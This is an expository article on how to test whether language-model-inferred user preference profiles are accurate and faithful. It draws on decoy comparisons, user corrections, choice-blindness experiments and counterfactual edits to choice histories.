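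In a separate survey, users compared the model's labels with topics that an older method had extracted from a database of known entities. Fifty-seven percent preferred the model's labels, and 20 percent rated the two equally. This shows that the model described people's viewing better than the older method, but not whether its labels were specific to each person, because both the labels and the topics came from that person's own history.

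### Single statements with confidence scores

Forer advised asking about separate statements. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) did this with a system that reads a person's emails or watches their screen and writes statements about them, each with a confidence score from 1 to 10. Eighteen people, most of them from an academic institution, ran the system on their last 200 emails and marked a sample of its statements as accurate or inaccurate. They marked 76 percent of the full system's statements as accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence score.

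Forer's students accepted 78 percent of the statements in a sketch that had nothing to do with them. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 76 percent for the email-based statements, because many of those were much more specific. One was that the person found notifications from Academia.edu annoying, which few people would accept by chance. But another was that the person knew that investing carries risks, including the loss of money, which most adults know. Without decoys, we can't say how much of the 76 percent came from statements that would be true of most people.

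Shaikh and colleagues note that a system could easily produce accurate statements by being obvious, for example by stating that the user is using a computer. They also tested two simplified versions of their system. In yes-or-no judgements, people accepted 73 and 74 percent of the statements from these versions, which was not significantly different from the rate for the full system. But a difference appeared when the same people ranked the versions' outputs against each other. The full system won 62 percent of its comparisons, while the simplified versions won 46 and 42 percent of theirs.

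As Forer had found 76 years earlier, participants' overall impressions were also more favourable than their judgements of individual statements. They rated the statements 6.47 out of 7 for general accuracy, even though they had marked about one in four as inaccurate.

Confidence scores can make a profile more honest by marking guesses as guesses. Shaikh and colleagues measured how well the scores matched people's judgements with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for accurate, 0 for inaccurate). The full system scored 0.17, where lower is better, compared with 0.36 for a version that couldn't look up its older statements. However, a system that gave every statement a confidence of 76 percent would have scored 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18. By this measure, the confidence scores did little to separate true statements from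 false ones, though they would have done better if the system hadn't been so underconfident.

The system was sometimes confident in statements based on misleading evidence. One participant reported a statement, rated fairly high in confidence by the system, that came from a phishing email. The model had treated the scammer's message as evidence of the participant's interests. The statement was grounded in the inbox but false, which the participant could see at once and an outside rater with the same emails might not have.

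### A fairer test

None of these studies took all the precautions that their results suggest. Sguerra and colleagues came closest, since they used users' own profiles and real decoys. A better test would keep both but change how the evaluator chooses the decoys and the user's task.

The decoys should describe people who resemble the user. For Mara, a suitable decoy would describe someone who asked an assistant similar questions and chose between similar pairs of answers. The same model should write both profiles, with the same prompt and from the same number of choices, so that the user can't pick out their own by its style or length. The evaluator should remove names and other details that the user could recognise from memory, and ask outsiders to check that the two profiles are about equally flattering.

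The evaluator should then split the profiles into single statements and pair each statement from the user's profile with a decoy on the same subject. The user sees both in random order and has to pick the one that describes her better. This forced choice removes the effect of a general willingness to agree, because someone who would accept any statement can still pick only one from each pair, and will be right about half the time.

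Forced choices also make weak results look weak. Take the invented users who accept 80 percent of their own profiles and 60 percent of strangers'. If they pick the one they would accept and guess when they would accept both or neither, and if their two verdicts are independent, they will pick correctly with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(0.8-0.6)=0.6.$$

So an approval rate of 80 percent becomes a success rate of 60 percent, when guessing would achieve 50. One user can provide useful evidence if she judges enough pairs. Someone who guessed on 20 pairs would get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time. This figure holds only if the pairs are independent, so the evaluator should avoid using several statements that express the same preference.

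If the other person closely resembles Mara, some of the decoy statements will be true of her too, and she may pick one for good reason. A user with common tastes could therefore do badly on this test even though her profile was entirely true. To detect this, the evaluator can also ask her whether each statement, taken on its own, is true of her. If she accepts both statements in most pairs, her profile may be accurate but not distinctive, whereas if she rejects both, it is probably wrong.

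Comparing a user's profile with a stranger's can also miss some errors. Mara's Profile A and Profile B were both inferred from her own choices, so she might easily pick either one over a stranger's. To find out which is faithful, the evaluator has to show her both and ask whether she cares more about short answers or answers that commit to a position. Her answer is useful only to the extent that she knows why she made those choices.

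## What users' corrections show, and where users can be wrong

If Mara marks the statement "wants short answers" as inaccurate, a developer learns only that something is wrong with it. If she writes "I don't mind long answers, I mind answers that never commit", the developer also learns what is wrong and has an alternative statement to test. She might instead write that the statement used to be true, that it holds only at work, or that it describes her sister, who borrows the account. Each of these corrections calls for a different fix, and a rating alone wouldn't show which one is needed.

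### Why users rejected Meta's descriptions

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook. A language model infers a user's interests from recent activity. The user can read a selection of these interests in plain words, remove the wrong ones and add others. In 7,261 ratings, 393 users judged about 88.5 percent of the displayed interests accurate.

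The reasons for rejection are more informative than the approval rate. In 41 percent of rejections, users had viewed the content but weren't personally interested in it. In 29 percent the interest had been a passing one, in 21 percent users had no personal interest, and the other 9 percent gave other responses. These percentages cover only the rejected interests. If they apply to the same ratings as the approval rate, fewer than 5 percent of all displayed interests were ones that users had viewed but didn't care about.

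About 70 percent of the rejections concerned content the person had actually watched. Adding a date would correct many of the entries for passing interests, but not an interest inferred from videos someone watched just because a friend had sent them.

Meta's main safeguard is to keep an inferred interest only if the system can link it to at least three events in the user's history. The next table shows how this affects precision (the share of the remaining interests that match a reference profile) and recall (the share of the reference profile's interests that remain).

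| Supporting events required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 46.2% |
| At least one | 74.5% | 41.5% |
| At least three | 77.4% | 28.7% |

Requiring one supporting event produced most of the gain in precision, and raising the requirement to three caused most of the loss in recall. A language model wrote the reference profile, so the figures measure agreement with another model's reading of the user, not with the user. The filter also can't address the most common reason for rejection, because thirty videos watched without interest still count as thirty supporting events.

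Guo and colleagues evaluated their own system, and users saw only the interests that remained after it had filtered, merged and ranked them. The 88.5 percent therefore applies to interests that Meta had selected for display. The study used no decoys, so it's unclear how many of a stranger's interests the same users would have accepted.

Users who only rate a list of interests can't report what is missing from it. In a separate test, users confirmed proposed interests and added those the model had left out. About 81 percent of the first ten interests from Meta's specialised model matched the resulting lists, but those ten covered only 29 percent of the interests on the lists. This low coverage is partly unavoidable, because ten entries can't cover a long list.

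### Reviewing a profile with the evidence beside it

Users can correct a profile in more detail if they can see what the model inferred it from. Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 employees of one organization in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*. Their system profiles how people communicate, not what they prefer, but having users review a profile would work the same way for preferences. OpenAI's o1 model read 90 days of each person's meeting transcripts and chat messages, then rated the person on the 92 items of a communication-style questionnaire. Participants rated themselves on the same items before seeing the model's ratings and the excerpts behind them.

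Many participants recognised themselves in the model's assessment at once, and one said it was better than their own, at least in a professional setting. But the model's ratings matched the participants' own on only 24 percent of items, and the two differed by an average of 1.39 points on a five-point scale. Some errors were systematic. The model rated people 1.69 points higher than they rated themselves on preciseness and about one point higher on expressiveness. Shang and colleagues suggest that people edit and structure their messages at work, so almost anyone would look precise in them.

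The participants' comments included 411 reviews of single traits. They agreed with the model in 141 reviews and defended their own rating in 142. They adopted the model's rating in 31 and compromised in 42, so they changed their self-rating in about 18 percent of reviews. The other 55 had no clear outcome. These counts are rough, because elsewhere the paper reports 99 compromises instead of 42.

When participants rejected a rating, they often identified a mistake that no one could have found from the numbers. The system had attributed other people's remarks to one participant who was hosting the meeting. It had mistaken another's sarcasm for sentimentality, and a manager's discussion of project risks for personal anxiety. One participant objected that any teammate would have looked dominant in the same meetings. An evaluator could test that objection by checking how the model rates other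 people who run those meetings.

It's harder to say what the changed self-ratings show. Some participants had probably been wrong about themselves. One had reported rarely making people laugh, and then read examples of doing so. But the researchers had instructed the model to find examples of people demonstrating each trait. Participants therefore saw their well-structured messages, but the model didn't also search for their rambling ones, and seeing only supporting examples could lead someone to change an accurate self-rating. One participant, reviewing a rating for conciseness, asked whether there were 75 short messages and only one or two long ones. Shang and colleagues recommend that future systems also look for counter-evidence.

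The participants also ranked replies that a model had written for them in ten workplace scenarios, without knowing how it had produced each one. They ranked the reply based on the model's profile first 42.5 percent of the time, a generic reply 32.5 percent and a reply based on their self-ratings 25 percent. People may describe their own style poorly, but the replies based on the model's profile also drew on excerpts from the participants' real conversations, which would have helped whether the model or the participants had rated their style.

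### Values inferred from a month of chats

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people to examine what a model had inferred from their conversations. The participants, mostly in their early twenties, had texted a chatbot called Day for about a month. A model then mapped the topics they had discussed and answered a 57-item values questionnaire on each person's behalf. The participants had also answered it themselves.

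Eighteen of the 20 users agreed that the topic map was accurate. But when they compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the model's, 15 picked the one based on their own. Users can therefore find a model's description accurate and still prefer their own when they see both.

The five who picked the model's chart weren't necessarily wrong about themselves. One of them realised she had misread some of the survey questions. Another thought she had chosen too many middle answers, a habit she put down to being Korean. So a self-report can be a poor record of what a person believes about herself, whether or not that belief is true.

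Two other users responded in different ways when the model gave a 2 to a value they had rated 5 out of 6. For one man, the value was his country's security, which the model rated low because he had never mentioned it to the chatbot. When the model explained that he didn't really think about it, he gave up his own answer and said, "Wait, this one is really true." Yun and colleagues consider this an example of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. For a woman, the value was caring for nature, and she replied that she did care a lot but wasn't doing much about it. Her correction separated the value from her behaviour, so a profile could record both.

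Shang and colleagues' system also gave low ratings to traits it found no evidence for. This worked well for anger, since people who never snap at colleagues leave no record of snapping, but it works badly for things people do silently, such as thinking before they speak.

### How well people know their own reasons

Doubts about self-knowledge are much older than language models. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. As Wu recounts it, people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences they thought they saw in the stockings.

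In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people would notice if someone switched their choice. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained why, but the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other face. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the switches at the time, and otherwise gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

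Wu repeated the experiment with the kind of choice many profiles are built from. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from an AI system. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their selection, and asked them to justify it. They failed to report 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

For example, one pair of answers explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the answer that linked Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this second answer as "specific and accurate" and cited its claim about the object's brightness.

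Participants may have noticed more than they reported. Some of their justifications matched their original answer even though they hadn't objected to the swap. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, including nine who described it afterwards without having objected to any swap. Wu also cites a 2025 study in which pupil measurements suggested that people sometimes detect a swap without reporting it. Wu argues that this makes no difference to a company that collects only the recorded choices. But it does matter for judging self-knowledge, because someone who doesn't report an error may still know what she prefers.

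The participants also had little reason to care which answer was better. They were reading unfamiliar text on subjects someone else had picked, and they agreed with the dataset's labels only 56 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. People do better on questions that matter to them, though participants in earlier experiments on moral attitudes still noticed only a third to a half of the switches.

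Finally, the page displayed only one answer, so participants had to rely on memory. A developer who asks Mara about a past choice can show her both answers side by side, with her pick marked. That should make it much easier for her to spot a wrongly recorded choice, but it wouldn't reveal her reason for choosing. People in the stocking experiment could see all four pairs and still didn't mention position when explaining their choice.

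### What a person wants and why she chose

These experiments mostly give reason to doubt people's explanations of why they chose something, which is different from doubting what they say they want. If Mara tells an assistant to keep its answers short, it should do so even if length had nothing to do with her past choices, because she is giving an instruction, which evidence about those choices can't refute. But if she says that she picked an answer because it was short, she is making a claim about a cause, and her other choices can be evidence against it.

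The system that Guo and colleagues describe stores a user's additions and removals separately from the model's inferences and gives them precedence until the user changes them. It also doesn't treat a newly added interest as evidence about what the person used to watch. Researchers testing whether a profile is faithful should make the same separation. Deleting an interest determines what the system should do next, but it doesn't prove that the interest never influenced the user's choices.

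People also know things about their choices that their history doesn't record. *RobustExplain* (2026) lists accidental clicks and shared accounts as sources of noise in recommendation data. A user who says "my son watched those" is reporting an event rather than her own motives, so Nisbett and Wilson's findings give little reason to doubt her.

But people's preferences aren't entirely fixed either. Wu cites follow-up experiments in which a switched preference for a face carried over into people's later choices, and in which reversing people's recorded political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote. Showing Mara a false profile could therefore make it somewhat true. She might read that she likes short answers, start choosing them, and so appear to confirm the profile. To avoid this, an evaluator should collect her own account, and some choices for later testing, before she sees the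 profile.

### When the user and the history disagree

A user can accept or reject a statement in her inferred profile, and her past choices may or may not support it. None of these four combinations proves the statement true or false.

| User | Choice history | How the statement could be true | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Supports | It names what drives her choices | A different reason also fits the choices, and she hasn't thought of it |
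| Accepts | Does not support | The evidence lies outside what the system records | It describes the person she would like to be |
| Rejects | Supports | It is accurate but unwelcome | The history reflects what she was shown, her job or another person |
| Rejects | Does not support | It is an unwelcome truth that her recorded choices don't reveal | The model guessed wrongly |

When the user and the history agree, they may not be two independent pieces of evidence. Mara may judge "wants short answers" by remembering the same choices that the model read. She would then recall usually picking the shorter answer, and might accept the statement through the same bad inference that the model made.

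A user who accepts a statement that her history doesn't support may pursue that interest elsewhere. One participant in the study by Shang and colleagues had philosophical discussions in person, where the system couldn't record them. Or the user may be describing an aspiration, which would fit figures reported by Guo and colleagues. Users who had added their own interests liked 11.6 percent of the videos recommended for those interests and 9.9 percent of their other recommendations. However, they were 1.6 percentage points more likely to skip the matching videos within three seconds, and they spent 10 percent less time on them. People may like the idea of watching videos about painting more than they like watching them. The system may also have found worse videos for those interests, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

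An aspiration is still worth recording. The profile could contain both "wants to see more about painting" and "usually watches reality TV to the end", and the user could decide which should guide her recommendations. A compromise such as "moderately interested in painting" would lose both facts.

A history can also support a false statement because of what the system showed the user. Suppose an app shows a man 40 cooking videos and 10 woodworking videos, and he watches 12 of the first and 6 of the second. By number of videos watched, cooking is his main interest, and it would pass Meta's three-event filter. But he watched only 30 percent of the cooking videos he was shown, compared with 60 percent of the woodworking ones. If he rejects "loves cooking", his correction is better evidence than the count. An evaluator also needs to know which videos he was shown but didn't watch, and many viewing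 histories don't record them.

But a user may also reject a statement because it is unflattering. In the study by Shang and colleagues, one participant preferred to seem less sentimental and less worried at work, but recognised both traits in the messages. The history deserves more weight when the user had real alternatives and made the choices herself in varied situations, and less when she can point to a specific fault in it, such as a shared account. When neither applies, the evaluator should leave the question open and test it with new choices.

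If the user rejects a statement about her and her history also counts against it, a developer can usually drop it. The statement could still be true if it describes an unpleasant habit that her recorded choices don't reveal, but the model would then have no good grounds for claiming it.

### Preferring choices that make sense

A model could also try to settle such conflicts without the user's help, by checking whether a choice makes sense given the person's earlier ones. In *More Than What Was Chosen*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2026) contrast revealed preference, which takes choices at face value, with what they call coherent preference, which favours items that follow logically from the history. In their example, someone who usually watches fantasy and romance films watches an action film one day. Another person may have been using the account, or the viewer may have chosen the film because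 of a promotion, and a romantic fantasy might have suited the viewer better.

Park and colleagues applied the idea to purchases from Amazon's review data. For each customer, they took the next product bought and two others drawn at random. Google's Gemma model explained why the customer would buy each product and scored from 1 to 7 how logically the purchase followed from the customer's history. By this measure, roughly 30 percent of the real purchases made no logical sense. In 32 to 40 percent of cases, depending on the type of product, at least one of the two random products scored higher than the real purchase. If the scores were unrelated to what people bought and there were no ties, this would happen two thirds of the time. Coherence therefore contains information about people's choices, but a random product still often scored higher than the real one.

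The method doesn't replace the real purchase with the more coherent product. The recommender still learns to rank the purchase first, but it learns less from a comparison in which the purchase is the less coherent item. The weight on a comparison between items $i$ and $j$ is

$$w_{i,j}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is an item's adjusted coherence score, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty in that score, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the purchase scores 3, the other item scores 5 and both uncertainties are 1, the weight is 0.08. With the scores reversed it is 0.92. The average weights that Park and colleagues plot lie roughly between 0.47 and 0.60, so the real adjustment was much milder.

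The resulting recommender predicted unseen purchases better than the other systems tested. Its top pick from 30 products was correct 12.2 percent of the time for industrial and scientific goods, compared with 7.6 percent for the next best system. For groceries, the figures were 6.9 and 6.6 percent. In a live trial, customers clicked on 15.0 percent of its recommendations and 13.6 percent of those from a simpler version that also displayed reasons. The simpler version lacked the whole ranking stage, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of coherence. In the offline tests, though, versions without the coherence weighting generally did worse.

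For explanations of a single choice, coherence is again mostly plausibility. Gemma scored the coherence of each purchase in the same response that argued for it. Seven specialists, mostly engineers and data scientists, also scored about 400 of the explanations, and their scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.71. But they weren't the customers, so they could judge only plausibility. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) points out that an explanation for a recommendation can be fluent and factually accurate and still conflict with the user's interests.

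The better predictions show that, averaged over thousands of customers, a convincing link to a customer's history helps somewhat to predict what they buy. They don't show which of one customer's odd purchases was a mistake. The action film might be the first sign of a new interest, and a model that gives it less weight will take longer to reflect that interest.

Discounting the odd choice could entrench the wrong profile for someone like Mara. A model that has already inferred that she wants short answers will classify pair 8 as incoherent, because she chose the longer answer. But that choice reflected what she wanted, and pair 7 was the mistake. If the model ignores pair 8, Profile A fits all seven remaining choices and Profile B fits six. Given her error rate of one in five, the odds move from even to four to one in favour of the false profile. A model that started with Profile B would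 ignore pair 7 instead and reach the same odds in favour of the true profile. The developer would do better to show Mara both answers from pair 8 again and ask which she prefers, without asking her to explain the choice.

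## Changing the choice history to see whether the profile follows

An evaluator can also test a profile without the user's help by editing the choice history it came from. The same model then infers a new profile from the edited history, using the same prompt, and the evaluator compares this profile with the one that a correct reading of the edited history would give. If the evaluator reverses all of Mara's choices and the model still writes "wants short answers", it can't have based that statement on which answers she chose.

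| Edit to the choice history | Expected new profile |
|---|---|
| Reverse every choice | The reasons reverse |
| Assign the choices at random | No pattern |
| Remove the attribute that a reason cites, but keep the choices | That reason weakens or disappears |
| Swap in another user's choices | It describes the other user |
| Change only order, position or wording | Same as before |

Researchers have tried versions of several of these edits, but mostly on models that predict choices directly or on reasons inferred from many people's pooled choices, so the evidence about written profiles of individual users is indirect.

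### Reversing the choices

With all her choices reversed, Mara picks the longer, more hedged answer in pairs 1 to 6. "Wants long answers" and "wants answers that list considerations on each side" now each fit seven of the eight choices. A model that wrote Profile A or Profile B should now write its opposite. The edit therefore tests whether the model uses Mara's choices, but it can't show which profile was right. Balepur and colleagues found with single pairs that models can explain the other answer, so an unchanged profile suggests that the model didn't use the choices.

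Reversing a single choice can be more informative. If the evaluator reverses only pair 7, Profile B fits all eight choices and Profile A fits six. Given Mara's error rate of one in five, the odds move from even to 16 to 1 in favour of B. Reversing only pair 8 gives the same odds in favour of A. But if the evaluator reverses only pair 3, each profile fits six choices, so the odds should stay even. The evaluator has to work out the expected response to each edit before running it.

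Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, took this precaution in the closest published test. They used reward models built on two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama3.2-1B. Each reward model predicted which of two new answers a simulated user would prefer, given four of that user's past choices. Some simulated users always preferred the more helpful answer, for example, and others the more honest one. The researchers then reversed some of the past choices, and kept an edit only if every simulated user who fitted the edited history would prefer the other new answer. Every prediction that was correct before the edit should therefore have changed, but on average only 14 percent did.

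The models did use the history. Adding the past choices raised the Qwen model's accuracy on its own training examples from 48 to 97 percent in one dataset. But its accuracy on new examples from the same dataset was only 53 percent, when guessing would give 50. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked, and hardly used the labels that marked the chosen answers. When they told the Qwen model to pay attention to the labels, the share of predictions that changed rose from 7 to 9 percent in one dataset and fell from 21 to 8 percent in another.

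These models are very small by current standards, and larger ones may do much better. Their accuracy on new examples was only 51 to 60 percent, so many of their correct predictions were probably lucky guesses, with no inferred preference to reverse. The experiment also tested predictions, not written profiles. Still, it shows that a model can depend heavily on a history while making little use of the choices in it.

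Wang and colleagues also built a method that adjusts some of the model's weights for each user, and 78 percent of its predictions changed. Their analysis of a simplified version explains why the others might stay the same. Let $b$ be the difference between the scores of the two new answers before any adjustment, and $a$ the change that the user's choices make to it. The difference is $b+a$ with the original history and $b-a$ with every choice reversed. If $b=0.2$ and $a=0.5$, it goes from 0.7 to −0.3, and the prediction changes. If $b=0.6$, it goes from 1.1 to 0.1, and the prediction stays the same even though the reversal had its full effect on the scores. Evaluators should therefore also record how strongly a profile words each statement, because a change from "strongly prefers short answers" to "may prefer short answers" is a partial response.

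Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence for written reasons in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. Their method uses a model to propose reasons for individual choices, merges similar reasons, tests how well each one recovers the recorded choices, and keeps the best. They applied it to AlpacaEval, a dataset in which four annotators compared the same pairs of answers. They reversed the majority choice for each pair and had GPT-4o write reasons from 65 of the reversed pairs. With those reasons, GPT-4o agreed with 66 percent of the reversed choices in 65 other pairs, compared with 27 percent when it simply picked the better answer. In a larger version with 324 pairs for each step, the figures were 61 and 34 percent.

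A model can therefore write reasons that follow a reversed record, even when they contradict what it would normally prefer. But when Findeis and colleagues removed the steps that tested and filtered the reasons, agreement with the reversed choices was no better than chance, so a developer who accepts a model's first draft of a profile can't count on it to follow the user's choices. The result also depends on the model that applies the reasons. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same reasons from GPT-4o, and an evaluator who checked only its predictions would have blamed the reasons when the model had failed to apply them.

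### Assigning the choices at random

If the evaluator decides each choice by tossing a coin, the model should report no pattern. Eight choices are too few for this edit, because some attribute will nearly always fit a random history that short with at most one exception. A model that names such an attribute has described the history correctly but has not accounted for chance.

Longer histories give a clearer test because irrelevant attributes rarely fit fifteen choices that well, so a confident reason would nearly always be invented. The evaluator can also construct a history that lacks a particular pattern. For example, if any three of Mara's first six choices are reversed, brevity and commitment each fit exactly four of the eight choices. A profile that still mentions either is wrong about the edited history, although some other attribute may fit it by luck.

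The prompt has to let the model answer "no pattern" for both real and random histories, so the evaluator can compare how often the model reports a pattern in each.

*Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test that used past records instead of profiles. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, used a person's records for six tasks, such as tagging films and writing headlines. Shuffling the recorded actions, which broke the link between each situation and what the person did in it, lowered an overall quality index only from 100 to 98.7. But that index includes everything the model could do without any records. A more telling measure is how much the records raised the likelihood of the correct output. The gain was 0.041 per token (a word or part of a word) with the person's own records and 0.018 with the actions shuffled, so over 40 percent of the benefit remained. The records probably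 also helped as general examples of how to do the task.

### Removing the attribute that a reason cites

To test Profile B, the evaluator rewrites the answers in pairs 1 to 6 and pair 8 so that the ones Mara rejected are no more hedged than the ones she chose. The evaluator should also even out the hedging in pair 7, where the chosen answer is the more hedged one, so that commitment no longer varies within any pair. Mara's recorded choices stay the same.

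Nothing in the edited history supports "wants answers that commit to a position", while "wants short answers" still fits seven of the eight choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, each choice has a probability of one half under Profile B, because the two answers don't differ in the only respect that matters to it. The probability of all eight choices is then

$$0.5^8\approx 0.004$$

under Profile B and still about 0.042 under Profile A. A correct reading therefore favours A by about eleven to one. If the model keeps Profile B anyway, it didn't get that profile from the difference in hedging.

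Removing 40 words of caveats from a 150-word answer also shortens it, which weakens the evidence for Profile A, so the evaluator has to replace the caveats with neutral text of the same length. If a language model rewrites only the rejected answers, the inferring model may attribute the user's choices to the resulting difference in style. The evaluator should therefore have the chosen answers rewritten too, without changing how hedged they are.

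Deleting items is simpler when the history is a list. *Why This, Not That?* (2026) gives an example with a recommender that ranked *Alien* above *Braveheart* for an invented user. Removing *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* from the user's history reversed the ranking. Other science fiction films in the history, including *Apollo 13*, mattered much less, so "likes science fiction" would have been too broad an explanation. However, deletion removes whole choices along with the attribute being tested, and a statement in the profile may weaken merely because there is less evidence of any kind.

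*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses similar edits to compare the concepts that most affect a model's answer with the concepts that its explanation mentions. An evaluator could test a profile the same way by evening out length, commitment, warmth and humour in turn to see which edit changes the profile most. Suppose Profile B disappears when length is evened out but not when commitment is. The model would then have used length but written about commitment, so Profile B would be faithful to Mara but not to the model's own reasoning.

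An older method measures counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps a reader predict the model's behaviour on other inputs. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a person sees a model's answer and explanation, then says how the model would answer a different question or that they can't tell. A good explanation lets the person make correct predictions for many other inputs. Readers can sometimes guess correctly without the explanation, so *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) collects one prediction without it and another with it. Applied to profiles, the method would test whether reading "wants answers that commit" helps someone predict which edits will change the model's picks for Mara. Reading "wants good answers" would hardly improve those predictions.

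### Swapping in another user's choices

If the evaluator gives the model another user's history, the new profile should describe that user. But a randomly chosen user has usually asked about different things, so the profile may change merely because the topics differ.

In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing a user's history. Their system used six articles from that history to help assign a news article to one of fifteen categories. They then replaced the history in several ways without retraining the system.

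| History given to the system | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Built from other users' articles, matched on category and text | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

Most of the ten-point drop with a random user's history seems to reflect a change of topic rather than the loss of something personal the system had learned. With the matched articles, the drop was only 0.9 points. When the system saw only the category labels of the six articles, the gap between the user's own history and a random user's was 86 percent as large as it was with the text.

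Much of the drop with a random user's history also came from the history being misleading, rather than from the loss of a helpful one. A version of the system that Romanova and colleagues trained without any histories reached 77.1 percent, well above the result with a random user's history. It also mattered whether the system had trained on the users' data. In a further experiment, a user's own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points for users from the training data, but by only 0.65 points for new users, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An evaluator should therefore use people whose data the model hasn't trained on.

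A replacement history can match the original too closely. If someone reads only about football, that choice shows a preference, and a replacement history about football will preserve it. Romanova and colleagues acknowledge that their matched histories can't separate the user's identity from preferences that users share. Liu and colleagues sensibly match records on what was known before the person acted, such as the task, content and length, and let the action differ. Replacing records in this way reduced the gain in likelihood from 0.041 to 0.024, and swapping the person's whole set of records reduced it to 0.005.

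Ideally, another person would have chosen between the same pairs, as AlpacaEval's annotators did. The evaluator could then swap in that person's choices without changing the questions or answers. If the other person agreed with Mara on all eight pairs, the profile should stay the same even though the choices came from someone else.

### Edits that shouldn't matter

Shuffling the order of the pairs, switching which answer comes first, or writing "preferred" instead of "chosen" normally shouldn't change the profile. An accidental example comes from Romanova and colleagues, whose histories mistakenly labeled every news article "MOVIE:". When they retrained one version of the system without the label, its accuracy barely changed.

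Reordering a user's choices, switching the positions of the answers or rewording the text should leave the profile unchanged only if the evidence stays intact. The order of the choices matters when tastes change, since a user who chose long answers in January and short ones in June may now want short ones. If a user always picked the first answer, switching the positions removes the evidence for that habit, so the profile should change. Rewording the answers is riskier than rewording the labels, because a paraphrase can make an answer warmer or more confident.

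A model that ignores the history would pass all these tests. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deal with the same problem in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, which studies models that simulate a user from a given persona. When they change the persona's attitude to risk, they check that the simulated user's decisions about risk change and that its choice of phone-case colour doesn't. Tests of inferred profiles should likewise measure both the wanted changes and any unwanted ones.

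### Comparing two profiles statement by statement

The evaluator first has to decide whether the profile has changed. One way is to split the original and new profiles into statements, classify each original statement as unchanged, weaker, reversed or absent in the new profile, and list any new statements. This works better than measuring the overall similarity of the two texts, because "wants short answers" and "wants long answers" differ by only one word, while "wants short answers" and "values brevity" share no words and mean nearly the same thing.

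Whether the model followed a relevant edit depends on the statements the edit targets. If evening out the hedging removes "wants answers that commit", the model followed the edit. If "likes humour" also disappears, the evaluator should record that separately as unwanted drift.

A language model can make these comparisons, but it may treat a paraphrase as a change or miss the difference between "likes detail" and "likes only relevant detail". If its prompt describes the edit, it may also report a matching change that isn't there. The evaluator should therefore hide the edit from the model and test the model on pairs of statements whose relation is already known.

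*PraMem* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a shortcut that needs no second profile. Its system predicts what people will do on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou and keeps written notes about each user, such as that the user likes Apple's electronic products. Before the system accepts a proposed change to the notes, a model rewrites the user's recent actions to show a very different pattern, then judges whether the proposed change still holds. If the change still holds, the system discards it as ungrounded. Li and colleagues found that predictions got worse without this filter.

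The method catches statements that would be true of anyone, but it can also discard good ones. Suppose the edit changes which brands someone buys but not when she shops. "Buys household goods at the start of the month" would still be true, and the system would wrongly discard it. To avoid this, the edit has to change the behavior that the statement describes. The method also doesn't show what the model would have written from the edited history.

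### A score for following edits

The evaluator can combine the results in an edit-response score, which is the share of relevant edits that the model followed minus the share of irrelevant edits that also changed the profile. If a model follows 14 of 20 relevant edits, but its profile also changes after 8 of 20 irrelevant ones, the score is

$$\frac{14}{20}-\frac{8}{20}=0.70-0.40=0.30.$$

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always writes the same profile scores 0. A model that changes the profile after every edit, but in the right direction only half the time, scores −0.5.

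The two shares are worth reporting separately because models with the same score can need different repairs. A model that followed 6 of 20 relevant edits and never responded to an irrelevant one would also score 0.30, but its profiles respond too little to the evidence, whereas those of the model in the example also respond to things that aren't evidence. Some of the 8 unwanted changes may be variation between runs that would have happened without any edit.

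Forty edits also give an imprecise result. If the edits are independent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.29, so the true score could be from 0.01 to 0.59. With 100 edits of each kind, the range would be 0.17 to 0.43. Edits to the same history aren't independent, so spreading them over many users is better.

Errors by the judge usually move the measured score towards zero. Suppose the judge reports a change in 10 percent of the cases where nothing changed and misses 10 percent of the real changes. The measured score is then 80 percent of the true one, so a measured 0.30 corresponds to a true score of about 0.38.

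### General expectations and patterns in noise

A model can fail these tests by writing what it expects of people in general, whatever the record contains. Its profile stays the same after reversal and swapping, and is much the same for every random history. *Counterfactual Profile Perturbations for Recommendation Explanations* (2026) suggests a parallel in recommenders, which may recommend a very popular item to everyone, so that no change to a user's history would remove it. A statement such as "wants accurate answers" may also remain after most edits, and should, because it is true of nearly everyone. It is wrong if it remains after an edit that contradicts it, such as one that has the user pick the inaccurate answer every time.

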